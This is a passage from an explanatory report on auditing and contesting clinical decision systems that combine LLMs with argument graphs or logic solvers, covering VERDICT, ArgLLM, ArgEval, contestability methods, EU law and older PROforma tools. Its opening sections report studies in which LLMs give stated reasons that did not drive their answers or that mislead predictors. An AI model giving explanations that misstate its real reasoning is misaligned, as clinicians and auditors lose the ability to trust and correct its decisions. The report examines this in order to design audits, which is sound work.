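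The other reasons may still have mattered despite these low figures. If a patient has two clear signs of a disease, deleting either one should leave the diagnosis unchanged. Such redundancy may also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%), a difference Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. Some of the changes may also have been random, since deletions changed the answer more often when the model was already inconsistent across repeated runs.

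*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that models' explanations do help predict their behaviour on average. About 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for two small models. An LLM's stated reasons are therefore useful evidence about its behaviour, but a rate of 7% is too high for a safety decision that nobody checks further. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify only which reasons a model stated. Finding out whether those reasons affected the decision requires changing something and observing the result.

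### VERDICT, a design without arguments

VERDICT's definition of an accountable decision includes this kind of test. Researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory University and the Mayo Clinic describe the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026). It decides whether a patient meets the entry requirements of a clinical trial, using a logic solver instead of an argument graph. The solver is a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

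1. An LLM translates the trial's requirements into small conditions, such as "age at least 18", joined by *and*, *or* and *not*.
2. An LLM looks for each condition in the patient's record. The condition is *observed* if the record settles it, *imputed* if the record is silent but a written policy supplies a value, and *unresolved* if neither does.
3. The solver checks whether the requirements can hold together with the observed and imputed values. If they can, the patient is eligible. The solver may choose any value for an unresolved condition, and VERDICT lists these choices as assumptions.
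4. A second calculation finds the *pivotal conditions*, the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. An LLM describes the result in plain English but can't alter it.

Suppose the same method decided on a lung and required a donor under 70 with no infection and no COPD. The record gives the donor's age as 58, so the first condition is observed. It doesn't mention infection, and the hospital's policy treats an unreported infection as absent, so the second is imputed. Nobody knows whether the donor had COPD, and no policy covers it, so the solver would accept the lung on the assumption that the donor didn't. Changing any one of the three values would be enough to reverse the decision, so the solver would report only one of them as pivotal. An auditor shouldn't conclude from this that the other two don't matter.

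Assuming the best about unresolved facts suits trial screening, because staff examine the patient before enrolment. In one of the paper's examples, the trial was for people with a blood clot in the lung, and the patient was a 65-year-old man who had become short of breath after a hip operation. VERDICT classified him as eligible although his record confirmed only one inclusion requirement, his age. It listed 12 items for staff to check, including whether a scan had found a clot. With a donor lung, the same rule could treat an untested danger as absent, so a hospital would need a policy of assuming the worst about potentially fatal hazards.

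### What VERDICT achieved

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which an LLM makes the decision, using 552 patient-trial pairs from the SIGIR collection and 363 from the TREC collection. They also tested DLSC, an earlier method that combines an LLM with a solver, on the TREC pairs. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Collection and LLM | VERDICT | Best LLM-only system | DLSC |
|---|---|---|---|
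| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | Not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | Not tested |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | Not tested |
| TREC, GPT-5 mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT came first every time, and DLSC's results show that adding a solver isn't enough by itself. But all the patient records were synthetic, and a panel of five GPT-5 prompts supplied the SIGIR labels. Of a sample of 1,000 TREC pairs, the researchers used only those whose trial already had a formal version, so the results don't cover trials that are hard to translate.

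With GPT-5 mini, VERDICT disagreed with the TREC labels 59 times, and the researchers traced the cause of each disagreement by hand. In 31 cases, VERDICT had filled in missing information differently from the people who made the labels. Another 14 arose because TREC's labels measure relevance, which is broader than strict eligibility. Mistranslated requirements caused ten, requirements that no patient record could settle caused three, and an incomplete trial description caused one. Such a breakdown would be very hard to produce for an LLM that gives only an answer and an explanation.

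A separate LLM checked the translation of 348 requirements and judged 94% fully correct. Most of the errors involved negation or how conditions were nested. That figure does not account for translations that lost part of a numerical range, which happened in at least four of the 40 trials, for example when "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". A 70-year-old patient would then pass the age requirement, and the solver's derivation would contain no error.

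VERDICT has a clearer advantage in consistency. LLM-only systems prompted with the written policy on missing information reached the decision it required in 65% to 68% of cases. Supplying the policy's result for each condition raised this to between 71% and 81%. VERDICT applies the policy by calculation, so identical formal facts always lead to the same decision.

A clinician also compared explanations without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician rated VERDICT's better than one competing system's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and better than another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. The clinical reviewers had coauthored the paper, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

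### Does changing a pivotal condition flip the decision?

If a system gives a condition as the reason for refusing a patient, changing that condition should reverse the refusal. On VERDICT's formal record, it does so 100% of the time, because the solver calculates both the decision and the pivotal conditions from the same formula.

Doctors work with text, so the researchers also ran the test starting from the text of patient records. For each patient a system had refused, GPT-5 rewrote the record to remove the stated obstacles. A second GPT-5 prompt discarded faulty rewrites, and the system then judged the new record from scratch. A clinician checked a sample of the accepted rewrites, and the researchers used the results to correct the rates.

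| System | Decisions that flipped | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84% | 81% (56–95%) |
| LLM that assesses each requirement in turn | 65% | 73% (65–82%) |
| LLM that lists what would have to change | 58% | 56% (44–67%) |
| LLM with a single general prompt | 49% | 51% (40–68%) |
| ZSPM, an earlier LLM matcher | 27% | 24% (17–30%) |

VERDICT probably does better than the LLM-only systems, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The clinician found only seven of VERDICT's 15 sampled rewrites valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems, and the corrected intervals for the top two systems overlap. The test also covered only refusals, so nobody checked whether changing a pivotal condition would turn an acceptance into a refusal, which matters more when an organ is unsafe.

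VERDICT's guarantee therefore covers the formal version of the record, not the text a doctor wrote. The paper warns that reviewers may mistake a formal derivation for a proof of the whole decision and check the extracted facts less carefully than they would check an ordinary explanation. An argument graph with exact-looking scores carries the same risk.

A solver is a good choice when people have already agreed on the requirements, as in a trial protocol. In the smoker's lung example, the requirement itself is disputed, so a solver has the same weakness as any fixed list of rules. Argument systems could still adopt VERDICT's labels for facts and its flip test.

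### An audit in six checks

The checks below apply to a system that uses an LLM to build an argument graph. Their order matters because there is little point in testing how strongly a false premise affects the verdict.

| Check | What the auditor does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace each premise | Find the passage or test result behind it, and confirm that it applies to this patient | An invented, misread or inapplicable reason |
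| 2. Rerun the calculation | Compute the verdict again from the stored arguments, links and scores | A software error, an altered record or an override outside the graph |
| 3. Repeat the extraction | Run the LLM several times on the same record | Facts, arguments or scores that change by chance |
| 4. Reword the arguments | Score paraphrases with the same meaning | Scores that depend on style |
| 5. Remove one argument at a time | Recalculate after each removal | A verdict that hangs on one weak argument, or a listed reason with no effect |
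| 6. Search for missing objections | Ask the critical questions again and consult someone who hasn't seen the graph | A danger that nobody included |

An invented warranty claim in Akhtar and Freeman's paper shows why the first two checks are both necessary. A ventilation unit has broken down, and a faulty sensor scores 0.907 in the graph, against 0.839 for a loose linkage. One argument for the sensor cites a service bulletin about sensor faults, but the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this unit's number ends in 2407. Rerunning the calculation would reproduce the wrong answer, and an auditor would find the mistake only by reading the bulletin.

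In the third check, the auditor should compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. When Bolla and colleagues asked the models each question ten times, the models repeated their answers in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. But the lists of concepts they gave as reasons overlapped by only 3% to 14%, though some of the difference may be in the wording. If an LLM supports the same verdict with different arguments each time, the graph on file is only one of many it could have written. Even when the runs agree, the reading may be wrong, because an LLM can misread a record the same way every time.

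The third check also provides a baseline for the fourth, because an auditor who skipped the repeats might blame the wording for changes that would have happened anyway. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 LLMs as judges and compared their agreement when a request was reworded with their agreement when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by far the most on the one that used an ordered scale. Base scores are also points on a scale, so they may also be sensitive to wording.

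Rewording a medical question can change a model's answer. In one of Bolla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini chose one genetic disorder for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, then chose another after a paraphrase meant to keep every clinical detail.

### Removing arguments from the lung decision

The lung that DF-QuAD accepted at 0.51 can also illustrate the fifth check. The supporting argument at 0.8 could be a clear CT scan, and the one at 0.6 could be a record of success with similar donors.

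| Argument removed | Combined support | Combined attack | Final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 | Accept |
| Clear scan | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | Reject |
| Similar donors | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Reject |
| Smoking objection | 0.92 | 0 | 0.96 | Accept |

The acceptance depends on both supporters, so the auditor should recheck each. The scan may be sound, but the selective-labels problem may make the past cases look better than they should. If so, the weaker supporter's score should be lower, and even a small reduction would reverse the verdict.

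An auditor who removes arguments one at a time can miss an important reason if the graph repeats it. With three copies of the smoking objection, the proposal scores 0.46. Removing any one copy raises the score to 0.465, which still leads to a refusal, so each copy appears unimportant. Removing all three raises it to 0.96. The auditor should therefore also test removing all the arguments that rest on the same evidence together.

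These removals test only the calculation. To test the LLM, the auditor has to delete a fact from the donor's file and run the whole system again. In the earlier example, deleting the note about the two other hospitals would bring the objection's score back to 0.9 and change the refusal to an acceptance, even though no argument mentioned the note. The auditor should run the system several times on each version of the file, in case the score changed by chance.

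The sixth check needs to be thorough because even a minor omission could reverse a decision this close. By the same arithmetic, one more independent objection with a strength of just 0.2 would reduce the accepted proposal from 0.51 to 0.5, and the system would refuse the lung. An auditor can start by listing every abnormal result in the donor's file and marking the argument that uses it. A positive bacterial culture that appears in no argument needs an explanation. This check will still miss any hazard that isn't in the file.

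A hospital won't have time for all six checks before a transplant. Programs can run the second and fifth checks almost instantly, and a doctor can trace the few premises the verdict depends on. The hospital can run the more extensive repeats and rewordings on a sample of past decisions.

### What to keep on record

An auditor can do none of this if the system saves only its verdict and a summary. Akhtar and Freeman propose a record from which someone could reconstruct the whole decision. Adapted to organ offers, and with VERDICT's labels for facts added, it would contain:

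- the donor's file and the guidelines exactly as they stood at the time, with version numbers
- each extracted fact, marked as observed, imputed or unresolved, and the policy behind any imputed value
- each argument, with its source passage, its links and the versions of the model and prompt that produced it
- every base score and final strength, before and after human review
- the formula, its settings and the threshold for acceptance
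- rejected arguments, and the name and reasons of whoever rejected, changed or added anything
- the final decision and the person who authorised it.

The record should also include the LLM's complete output and any reasoning the provider makes available, because rerunning the model later may not reproduce them. VERDICT's developers, for example, couldn't fix the random seed on the hosted models they used. A provider may also withdraw a model.

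People must be able to add to the record but not overwrite it. Akhtar and Freeman's software doesn't yet meet this requirement, because a second edit to an argument replaces the first. Its display can also mislead. It showed two options with margins of 0.045 and 0.044 as 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could easily read as near certainty about both.

Much of the proposal has not been built. The examples use synthetic data, and nobody has measured whether the records improve decisions or how much work they create. Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the software uses, and Freeman works for Trane, which makes heating and cooling equipment.

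In Akhtar and Freeman's software, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, so the record can show which model gave a score of 0.8 but not whether anyone else would have agreed. They suggest that a separate model could do the scoring. For a decision about an organ, that model should receive the source passage as well as the argument, and the record should keep both sets of scores so that an auditor can start with the arguments whose scores differ most.

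## Contesting and revising decisions

Most audits happen after the decision, which may be too late for the patient. A surgeon who spots a fault while a donor lung is still usable needs a way to change the decision. The hospital then has to decide whether to make the same change for later patients.

### What a person can contest

In the auditing example, DF-QuAD gave a lung a score of 0.485, just below the threshold of 0.5, because the smoking objection (0.95) outweighed a clear CT scan (0.8) and a record of success with similar donors (0.6). The table shows the effect of six objections to this decision, each made on its own.

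| Contested item | What the person says | Change to the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The smoking history belongs to another donor, and this one never smoked | Remove the smoking objection | 0.96, accept |
| A missing argument | The donor had no COPD | Add a reply, scored at 0.7, that attacks the smoking objection | 0.82, accept |
| A relation | The record of similar donors describes failures, not successes | Turn the support into an attack | 0.41, refuse |
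| A score | This donor smoked too little to justify 0.95 | Lower the objection's score to 0.85 | 0.535, accept |
| A missing option | Test the lung on a machine before deciding | Build a separate graph for that option | 0.485 for the original proposal, and a new score for the test |
| The decision rule | Quadratic energy suits this decision better | Replace the formula | 0.58, accept |

Adding the reply about COPD and lowering the smoking objection's score both lead to acceptance. The reply is the better correction because it puts the surgeon's reason into the graph, where a colleague can see and attack it, while a lower score shows only that someone judged the objection weaker.

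Replacing the formula changes the refusal to an acceptance even though nobody disagrees about the lung. The new formula also affects every other donor, so no surgeon should be able to replace it for a single patient. The missing option is the hardest to add, because a system that can only accept or refuse cannot represent it. ArgEval lets users edit the list of treatments as well as the arguments, the facts about a patient and the definitions of those facts.

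### What ArgLLM guarantees

An objection is of little use if the system can ignore it or respond to it in the wrong direction. Freedman and colleagues therefore define two properties that a semantics should have. They call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the root has an even number of attacks and *con* if it has an odd number. The reply about COPD is a pro argument because it attacks an attacker.

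- **Base score contestability:** raising a pro argument's base score never lowers the root's final strength, and raising a con argument's base score never increases it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the root's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties in tree-shaped graphs, the only kind ArgLLM builds. Lowering the fallacious argument's score from the LLM's 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to correct ArgLLM's verdict. Someone who asks an ordinary LLM to reconsider has no such assurance about how it will respond.

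"Never lowers" still allows a correction to have no effect. Suppose the CT scan in the lung example had a score of 1. DF-QuAD's combined support would be 1 whatever the other supporter scored. A surgeon could show that the record of similar donors was worthless and cut its score from 0.6 to 0, but the lung's score would stay at 0.525. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which require a correction to make some difference. Under quadratic energy, the same correction would lower the lung's score from 0.65 to just over 0.50.

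These guarantees cover only the direction of a change in the score. A sound objection may move the score too little to cross the threshold, and the guarantees apply to false arguments as well as true ones.

### Working backwards from a verdict

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, start from the desired result and look for changes that would produce it. As in Qnt-Arg, each attack and support has a weight for its relevance. The weight runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the strength of the attacking or supporting argument. An earlier method, CE-QArg, looks for changes to base scores. The newer one leaves those alone and changes the weights:

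1. Choose a target strength for the root.
2. Raise one weight by a tiny amount ε (0.00001 in the experiments), recalculate the root's strength and divide the change by ε. This measures how sensitive the root is to that link. Restore the weight and do the same for every other link.
3. Move all the weights towards the target, changing the most influential ones most and keeping each between 0 and 1.
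4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the root is within 0.01 of the target. If that hasn't happened after 1,000 rounds, start again from different weights.

Some target strengths for the root argument cannot be reached by changing the weights. The root is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have a weight of 1, the supports for it have a weight of 0, and the remaining weights make its attackers as strong as possible. Yin and colleagues prove that every strength between these extremes can be reached in a graph without cycles.

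In the paper's own example, a film has a strength of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3, which seems to be out of reach. The printed figures imply that no choice of weights could bring the film below about 0.78, because most of its strength comes from its own base score. The user would have to contest that score instead. Similarly, in a medical system that gives the root a high base score, doctors could dispute the relevance of every argument without changing the verdict.

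In tests on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the method always reached its target. The target was the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed. Half of the runs took less than about an eighth of a second. The method also succeeded on denser graphs built like small neural networks, although the slowest group took 12.5 seconds on average. Nobody judged whether the new weights were reasonable, and no users took part.

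The method is risky for safety decisions because it can move a decision's strength so far. If all the weights in the refused lung's graph start at 1, the attainable strengths run from 0.025 to 0.96. Someone who wanted the lung could reduce the weight of the smoking objection to 0.86 and get a strength of 0.55, which would mean acceptance. A colleague who distrusted the lung could halve the weights of both supporting arguments and get 0.32. Neither would have to change the wording of any argument, and either could easily write a plausible note afterwards, such as "smoking matters slightly less for this donor".

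Changing the weights to get a preferred verdict is harmless for a film recommendation, because the weights represent the viewer's taste, which the viewer knows best. But a surgeon's wish to use a lung is not evidence of how much smoking damaged it. Hospitals could still use the method to find decisions that a small change to one weight would reverse, and doctors should then look for better evidence about that weight. To stop people from using the method to justify a verdict they had already chosen, the hospital could require them to state their evidence and proposed weight before the program shows which weights would reverse the decision.

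### Local and global revision

ArgLLM builds a new graph for each claim, so its users can make only *local* revisions, which correct one decision. ArgEval also allows *global* revisions, which correct the arguments shared across decisions.

Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if correcting its reasoning on one case can improve its results on other cases of the same kind. The definition requires only that improvement is possible, so a correction can also make a globally contestable method worse.

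The cause of a mistake determines what kind of revision it needs. If a clerk typed the wrong age, the doctor should correct that patient's record and leave the shared arguments alone. A patient's preference for fewer hospital visits should also change only that patient's record, since other patients may feel differently. If the LLM misread a scan report because the system defined a term badly, it will probably misread similar reports, so the definition needs to change.

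Dejl and colleagues tested global revision on the imaginary glioblastoma patient for whom ArgEval had scored surgery and the longer course of radiotherapy too highly. Both had ranked above the drug temozolomide, which was a possible treatment. The researchers made two corrections:

- They slightly raised the scores of the arguments against the longer course and lowered the scores of those for it, which brought the treatment just below 0.5.
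- They rewrote the descriptions of two facts that ArgEval uses to judge surgery, so that the LLM would recognise the risks of operating on a tumour in the thalamus.

ArgEval then got every treatment right for this patient. Across all 360 patients, the share of labels it matched rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels out of 3,240. Its ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978, the best result for any method using the same LLM. But the LLM answering directly had matched 87.75% of labels, so the corrected system was ahead by about three labels.

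This is good evidence that one correction can spread, but not that doctors would achieve a similar gain. The researchers made the changes themselves, on a version they chose because its moderate performance left room for improvement. They measured the gain on the same set of patients in which they had found the mistake. That set contained every combination of a few facts, so a third of the patients had tumours in the thalamus, and each patient had an otherwise identical counterpart of the other sex. A clinic where such tumours are rare would gain less from the correction to surgery. Dejl and colleagues also report only the net result, which doesn't show how many correct labels became wrong. They leave user studies to future work.

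### How a correction can harm other patients

A simplified graph for the longer course of radiotherapy, with invented scores, shows how a correction can go wrong. The treatment has a neutral base score of 0.5, and the system recommends it if DF-QuAD gives it a final score above 0.5.

- One argument, scored at 0.8, supports the longer course for patients in good general condition.
- Another, scored at 0.6, opposes it for patients aged 70 or over.
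- A third, also scored at 0.6, opposes it for patients who live far from the hospital, because it takes 30 visits.

A fit patient of 75 gets 0.60, so the system recommends the longer course. The doctor thinks the shorter one is better and wants to correct the graph. Either lowering the supporting argument's score to 0.5 or raising the age objection's score to 0.9 would make the system recommend the shorter course.

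| Patient in good general condition | Before | Support lowered to 0.5 | Age objection raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75, lives nearby | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Aged 50, lives nearby | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Aged 50, lives far away | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Both corrections give the 75-year-old the same score, so that patient's graph is no basis for choosing between them. But lowering the support also removes the recommendation for the 50-year-old who lives far away, even though that patient may need the longer course and be willing to travel. The doctor was thinking about age and did not intend to change anything for younger patients.

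Raising the age objection is safer here because it affects only patients aged 70 or over. Some of them may still be strong enough to benefit from the longer course, so the doctor should check their results too. It is harder to find a correction that works for several patients at once. Yin and colleagues list a version of this problem as future work.

### A procedure for changing shared arguments

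A hospital should test changes to its shared arguments on old cases before adopting them, as software developers usually do before they release a change. The following procedure separates the urgent decision about one patient from the slower decision about everyone else.

1. **Decide the current case.** The responsible doctor makes a local correction, or overrules the system, and gives a reason. The patient shouldn't have to wait for a committee.
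2. **Let anyone propose a global change.** Doctors, patients and auditors may all notice mistakes. An LLM may draft a correction but must not apply it.
3. **Ask for evidence that fits the change.** A new contraindication needs a guideline or study that covers such patients. A new score needs outcome data, or the agreement of several experts who scored the argument independently. The fact that someone disliked a verdict is a reason to investigate, not evidence for a particular score.
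4. **Choose the narrowest change that fixes the fault.** A specialist who did not propose the change should review it and consider alternatives, such as adding a condition to an argument instead of lowering its score everywhere.
5. **Rerun past cases.** The program lists every verdict that would change, in either direction, and doctors review them. They should also keep some cases that nobody has used to design corrections.
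6. **Record the change.** The entry in the decision record needs the old and new versions, the evidence, the names of the proposer and the reviewer, and the verdicts that changed.
7. **Release it as a new version and watch the results.** If the change proves harmful, staff restore the previous version and find every patient whose decision depended on the bad one.

Rerunning cases in ArgEval takes little compute if only scores have changed, because an ordinary program can repeat the calculations. If someone rewrites the description of a fact, the LLM has to read every patient's record again and may extract different facts by chance. Because of the selective-labels problem, reviewers also can't tell from a rerun whether every new verdict is right.

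Undoing a bad change restores the earlier arguments, but it cannot recover a lung that has already been discarded. It can also disrupt later corrections, because someone may have adjusted another score to compensate for the mistake. Staff should therefore rerun the past cases after an undo as well. If an argument appears to be putting patients in immediate danger, a senior doctor should be able to suspend, during the review, automatic recommendations that depend on it. Deleting the argument could also be dangerous, because it might be the only objection to an unsafe treatment.

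### Tools for editing arguments

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application for ArgLLM that lets users edit the argument graph. The user enters a claim, and the program displays the arguments as boxes joined by links marked as attacks or supports. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider or add an attacker or supporter with a button, and the program then recalculates the verdict. They can also upload PDF documents for the LLM to draw on, or type an objection into a chat window for the program to turn into an argument. Users should check the link this creates, because the LLM could attach a valid objection to the wrong argument.

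Before starting, users choose one of three formulas, the number of layers of arguments the LLM writes (one or two) and the number of attackers and supporters for each argument (up to four of each). These choices are useful for experimenting, but a hospital would need to fix them in advance to stop people from choosing the formula that gives the answer they want. ArgLLM-App is a prototype for one user and one yes-or-no decision at a time, and works only with OpenAI's models. The paper reports no evaluation.

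*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for building arguments from collections of documents. The tool uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which the *grounds* are the evidence and the *warrant* is the often unstated assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. Other parts support the warrant, limit the claim or give the conditions under which the claim fails. A user can therefore accept the evidence and contest only the inference from it.

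One of the paper's scenarios concerns a redesigned cancer drug. GroundWork finds 16 pieces of evidence that the drug helps patients and four that it doesn't. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice, and the drug failed in a large clinical trial. The researcher accepts the mouse results but questions the warrant that a drug that works in mice will work in people, which none of the papers states. She narrows her claim to mice. In a QBAF that treats each argument as one unit, she could only have lowered the score of the whole argument.

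GroundWork keeps the arguments extracted from the documents in a fixed graph, and users work on a separate one. The LLM can suggest changes, but none takes effect until a person accepts it. The program marks a summary as stale when an edit makes it out of date. A hospital could use all three features in its own revision procedure. However, GroundWork uses an LLM to assess how well the evidence supports a claim, and to reassess it after each edit. Users therefore don't get ArgLLM's guarantee about which direction a correction will move the result.

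Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist in guided sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, but they wanted more than a label for support or attack. The lawyer gives more weight to recent rulings and higher courts, and the immunologist checks whether a paper has passed peer review. The analyst worried about losing control, because sorting through documents by hand was also a way of learning what they contained. The study didn't compare GroundWork with another tool or measure whether people corrected mistakes with it. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system, which neither tool's developers have answered.

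### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data.

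Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a recommendation that a surgeon seriously reviews, but it may still apply if the reviewer always follows the score. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. For a donor lung, any rights would belong to the patient waiting for it, because the GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data.

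Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have certain decisions explained, but not to contest them. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare. Software that assesses a donor organ is more likely to count as a medical device. The Act regulates AI in medical devices separately, and Article 86 doesn't cover it unless the use also appears in Annex III.

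The first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the main high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the delayed part, so patients probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

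A separate package that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval when the AI amendments were published in July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

Global revisions can also have legal consequences. Cuatrecasas explains that suppliers may keep selling a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new obligations, unless its design changes significantly after that date. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier whether a planned revision would count as a significant change.

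An argument graph alone would satisfy neither article. Human intervention under Article 22 requires a person with the authority to change the decision, so recalculating a score after a patient objects doesn't qualify. Under Article 86, a patient needs an explanation in ordinary language, which "0.485 under DF-QuAD" wouldn't provide. But the graph contains much of what a good explanation needs. A hospital could write that it refused the lung because the donor's smoking outweighed a clear scan and good results with similar donors, and that the system would have accepted the lung without the smoking objection. The letter should also say that an LLM wrote and scored the arguments, and name the doctor who will consider any objection from the patient.

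## Results with users, in service and in safety cases

Researchers have mostly tested systems that combine LLMs with argument graphs on benchmark questions and imaginary patients. ProCLAIM stopped at the prototype stage, and a clinician who compared VERDICT's explanations saw only a few dozen of them. Older systems, whose arguments people wrote by hand, have had more practical use. Hospitals have tested several and used at least one routinely, and the Dutch police use argumentation to handle complaints from the public. These systems provide the best evidence of what happens when people work with explicit arguments, though most contain little or no machine learning.

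### Arguments for and against in a breast clinic

PROforma is a computer language for describing clinical decisions and the order in which doctors make them. For each decision, a PROforma program lists the options and uses the patient's data to build arguments for and against each one.

Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested TADS, a PROforma program that supports "triple assessment", a clinic at which doctors examine a patient with breast symptoms, take images and, if necessary, do a biopsy. TADS advises on four decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which scans to do, which kind of biopsy to do, and whether to refer, follow up or discharge the patient. The developers took its 125 arguments and facts from published guidelines, without using machine learning, and four senior consultants checked them.

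Twenty-four breast clinicians each worked through ten simulated patients, five with advice and five without. The screen always showed the patient's information and the options. With advice, it also put a green tick or a red cross next to each option, and clinicians could open the arguments, follow links to the guidelines and overrule the program.

| What the clinician did at least once for a patient | Without advice (120 patients) | With advice (120 patients) |
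|---|---|---|
| Departed from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| Departed in a way that could cause harm | 16 | 1 |
| Did so and then discharged the patient | 10 | 1 |

The effect is large, and the last row matters most because colleagues would be unlikely to catch the mistake after a discharge. But the same four consultants decided what counted as a departure, and TADS agreed with them on every decision, so a clinician could have got a perfect score by copying the ticks without reading the arguments.

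The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the ticks. The clinicians also never received bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the reasons helps a doctor notice a bad recommendation. A hybrid will sometimes give bad advice because its classifier or LLM will sometimes be wrong.

Clinicians liked TADS more after using it, and the number who agreed that computer support would benefit patients rose from 6 to 16 out of 24. Patkar and colleagues call their findings indicative, pending a full randomised trial.

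### Eight positive evaluations

In *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006) review TADS and other systems from the same family. They count eight evaluations with quantitative results, all positive.

| System | Decision it supports | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPSULE | Which drug a family doctor should prescribe | Decisions about 30% more accurate |
| LISA | Drug doses for children with leukaemia | Departures from the protocol fell from 37% of occasions to none |
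| RAGs | Whether a patient has a high genetic risk of breast or ovarian cancer | More accurate family trees, risk assessments and decisions |
| Retrogram | Which drugs to give a patient with HIV | More patients reached the target level of virus |
| CADMIUM | Whether a mammogram suggests cancer | Fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms |

Retrogram provides the best evidence of a benefit to patients, because its trial measured the virus in their blood. LISA's trial used old cases and measured whether doctors followed the protocol.

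CADMIUM is the closest to a hybrid of machine learning and explicit argumentation. Image-processing software searched mammograms for tiny deposits of calcium, and the program interpreted their pattern as probably benign or probably malignant. The radiographers who used it classified more abnormalities correctly. This shows that people can benefit from a program that combines automatic image reading with explicit reasoning. However, CADMIUM used conventional image processing, and a modern trained classifier can fail in ways that are harder to predict.

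Fox and colleagues calculate that if each evaluation had been equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of eight positive results would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. That figure would mean much less if researchers were less likely to finish or publish unsuccessful trials. Several of the evaluations also measured whether doctors followed a guideline or protocol the program showed them, which almost any clear reminder should improve.

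### Advice for cancer meetings

British hospitals discuss most cancer patients in multidisciplinary team meetings, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and others agree on a treatment. These meetings are overloaded. *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system* (2023), a study from Guy's Cancer Centre in London, cites a finding that about half of patients get two minutes or less of discussion.

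MATE, which also comes from Fox and Patkar's group, ranks the treatments for a breast cancer patient and shows the evidence for its advice. *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2012) reports an audit of MATE at the Royal Free Hospital in London, where the breast team was using it routinely. In a sample of 984, MATE's recommendations followed the guidelines 97% of the time and the team's 93.2%. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials.

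The difference is about 37 of 984 recommendations. It compares the program with the team, so it doesn't show how much the team improved by using the program. Some of the team's departures from the standard treatment may also have been right, since a patient can have a good reason to refuse it. The audit didn't measure whether patients lived longer or suffered fewer side effects.

A program can improve compliance with guidelines without weighing arguments. OncoDoc2, a French tool that guides doctors through a breast cancer guideline, raised the share of compliant decisions at one hospital from 79% to 93%, according to *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007). The study compared the periods before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes may have contributed. Still, showing the team the guideline may account for most of the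 improvement with all these systems.

Another drawback is that a doctor has to enter each patient's data into MATE by hand, according to the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*. An LLM could extract the data from the notes instead, but the team would then have to check what it extracted.

### A learned tree decides who can skip the meeting

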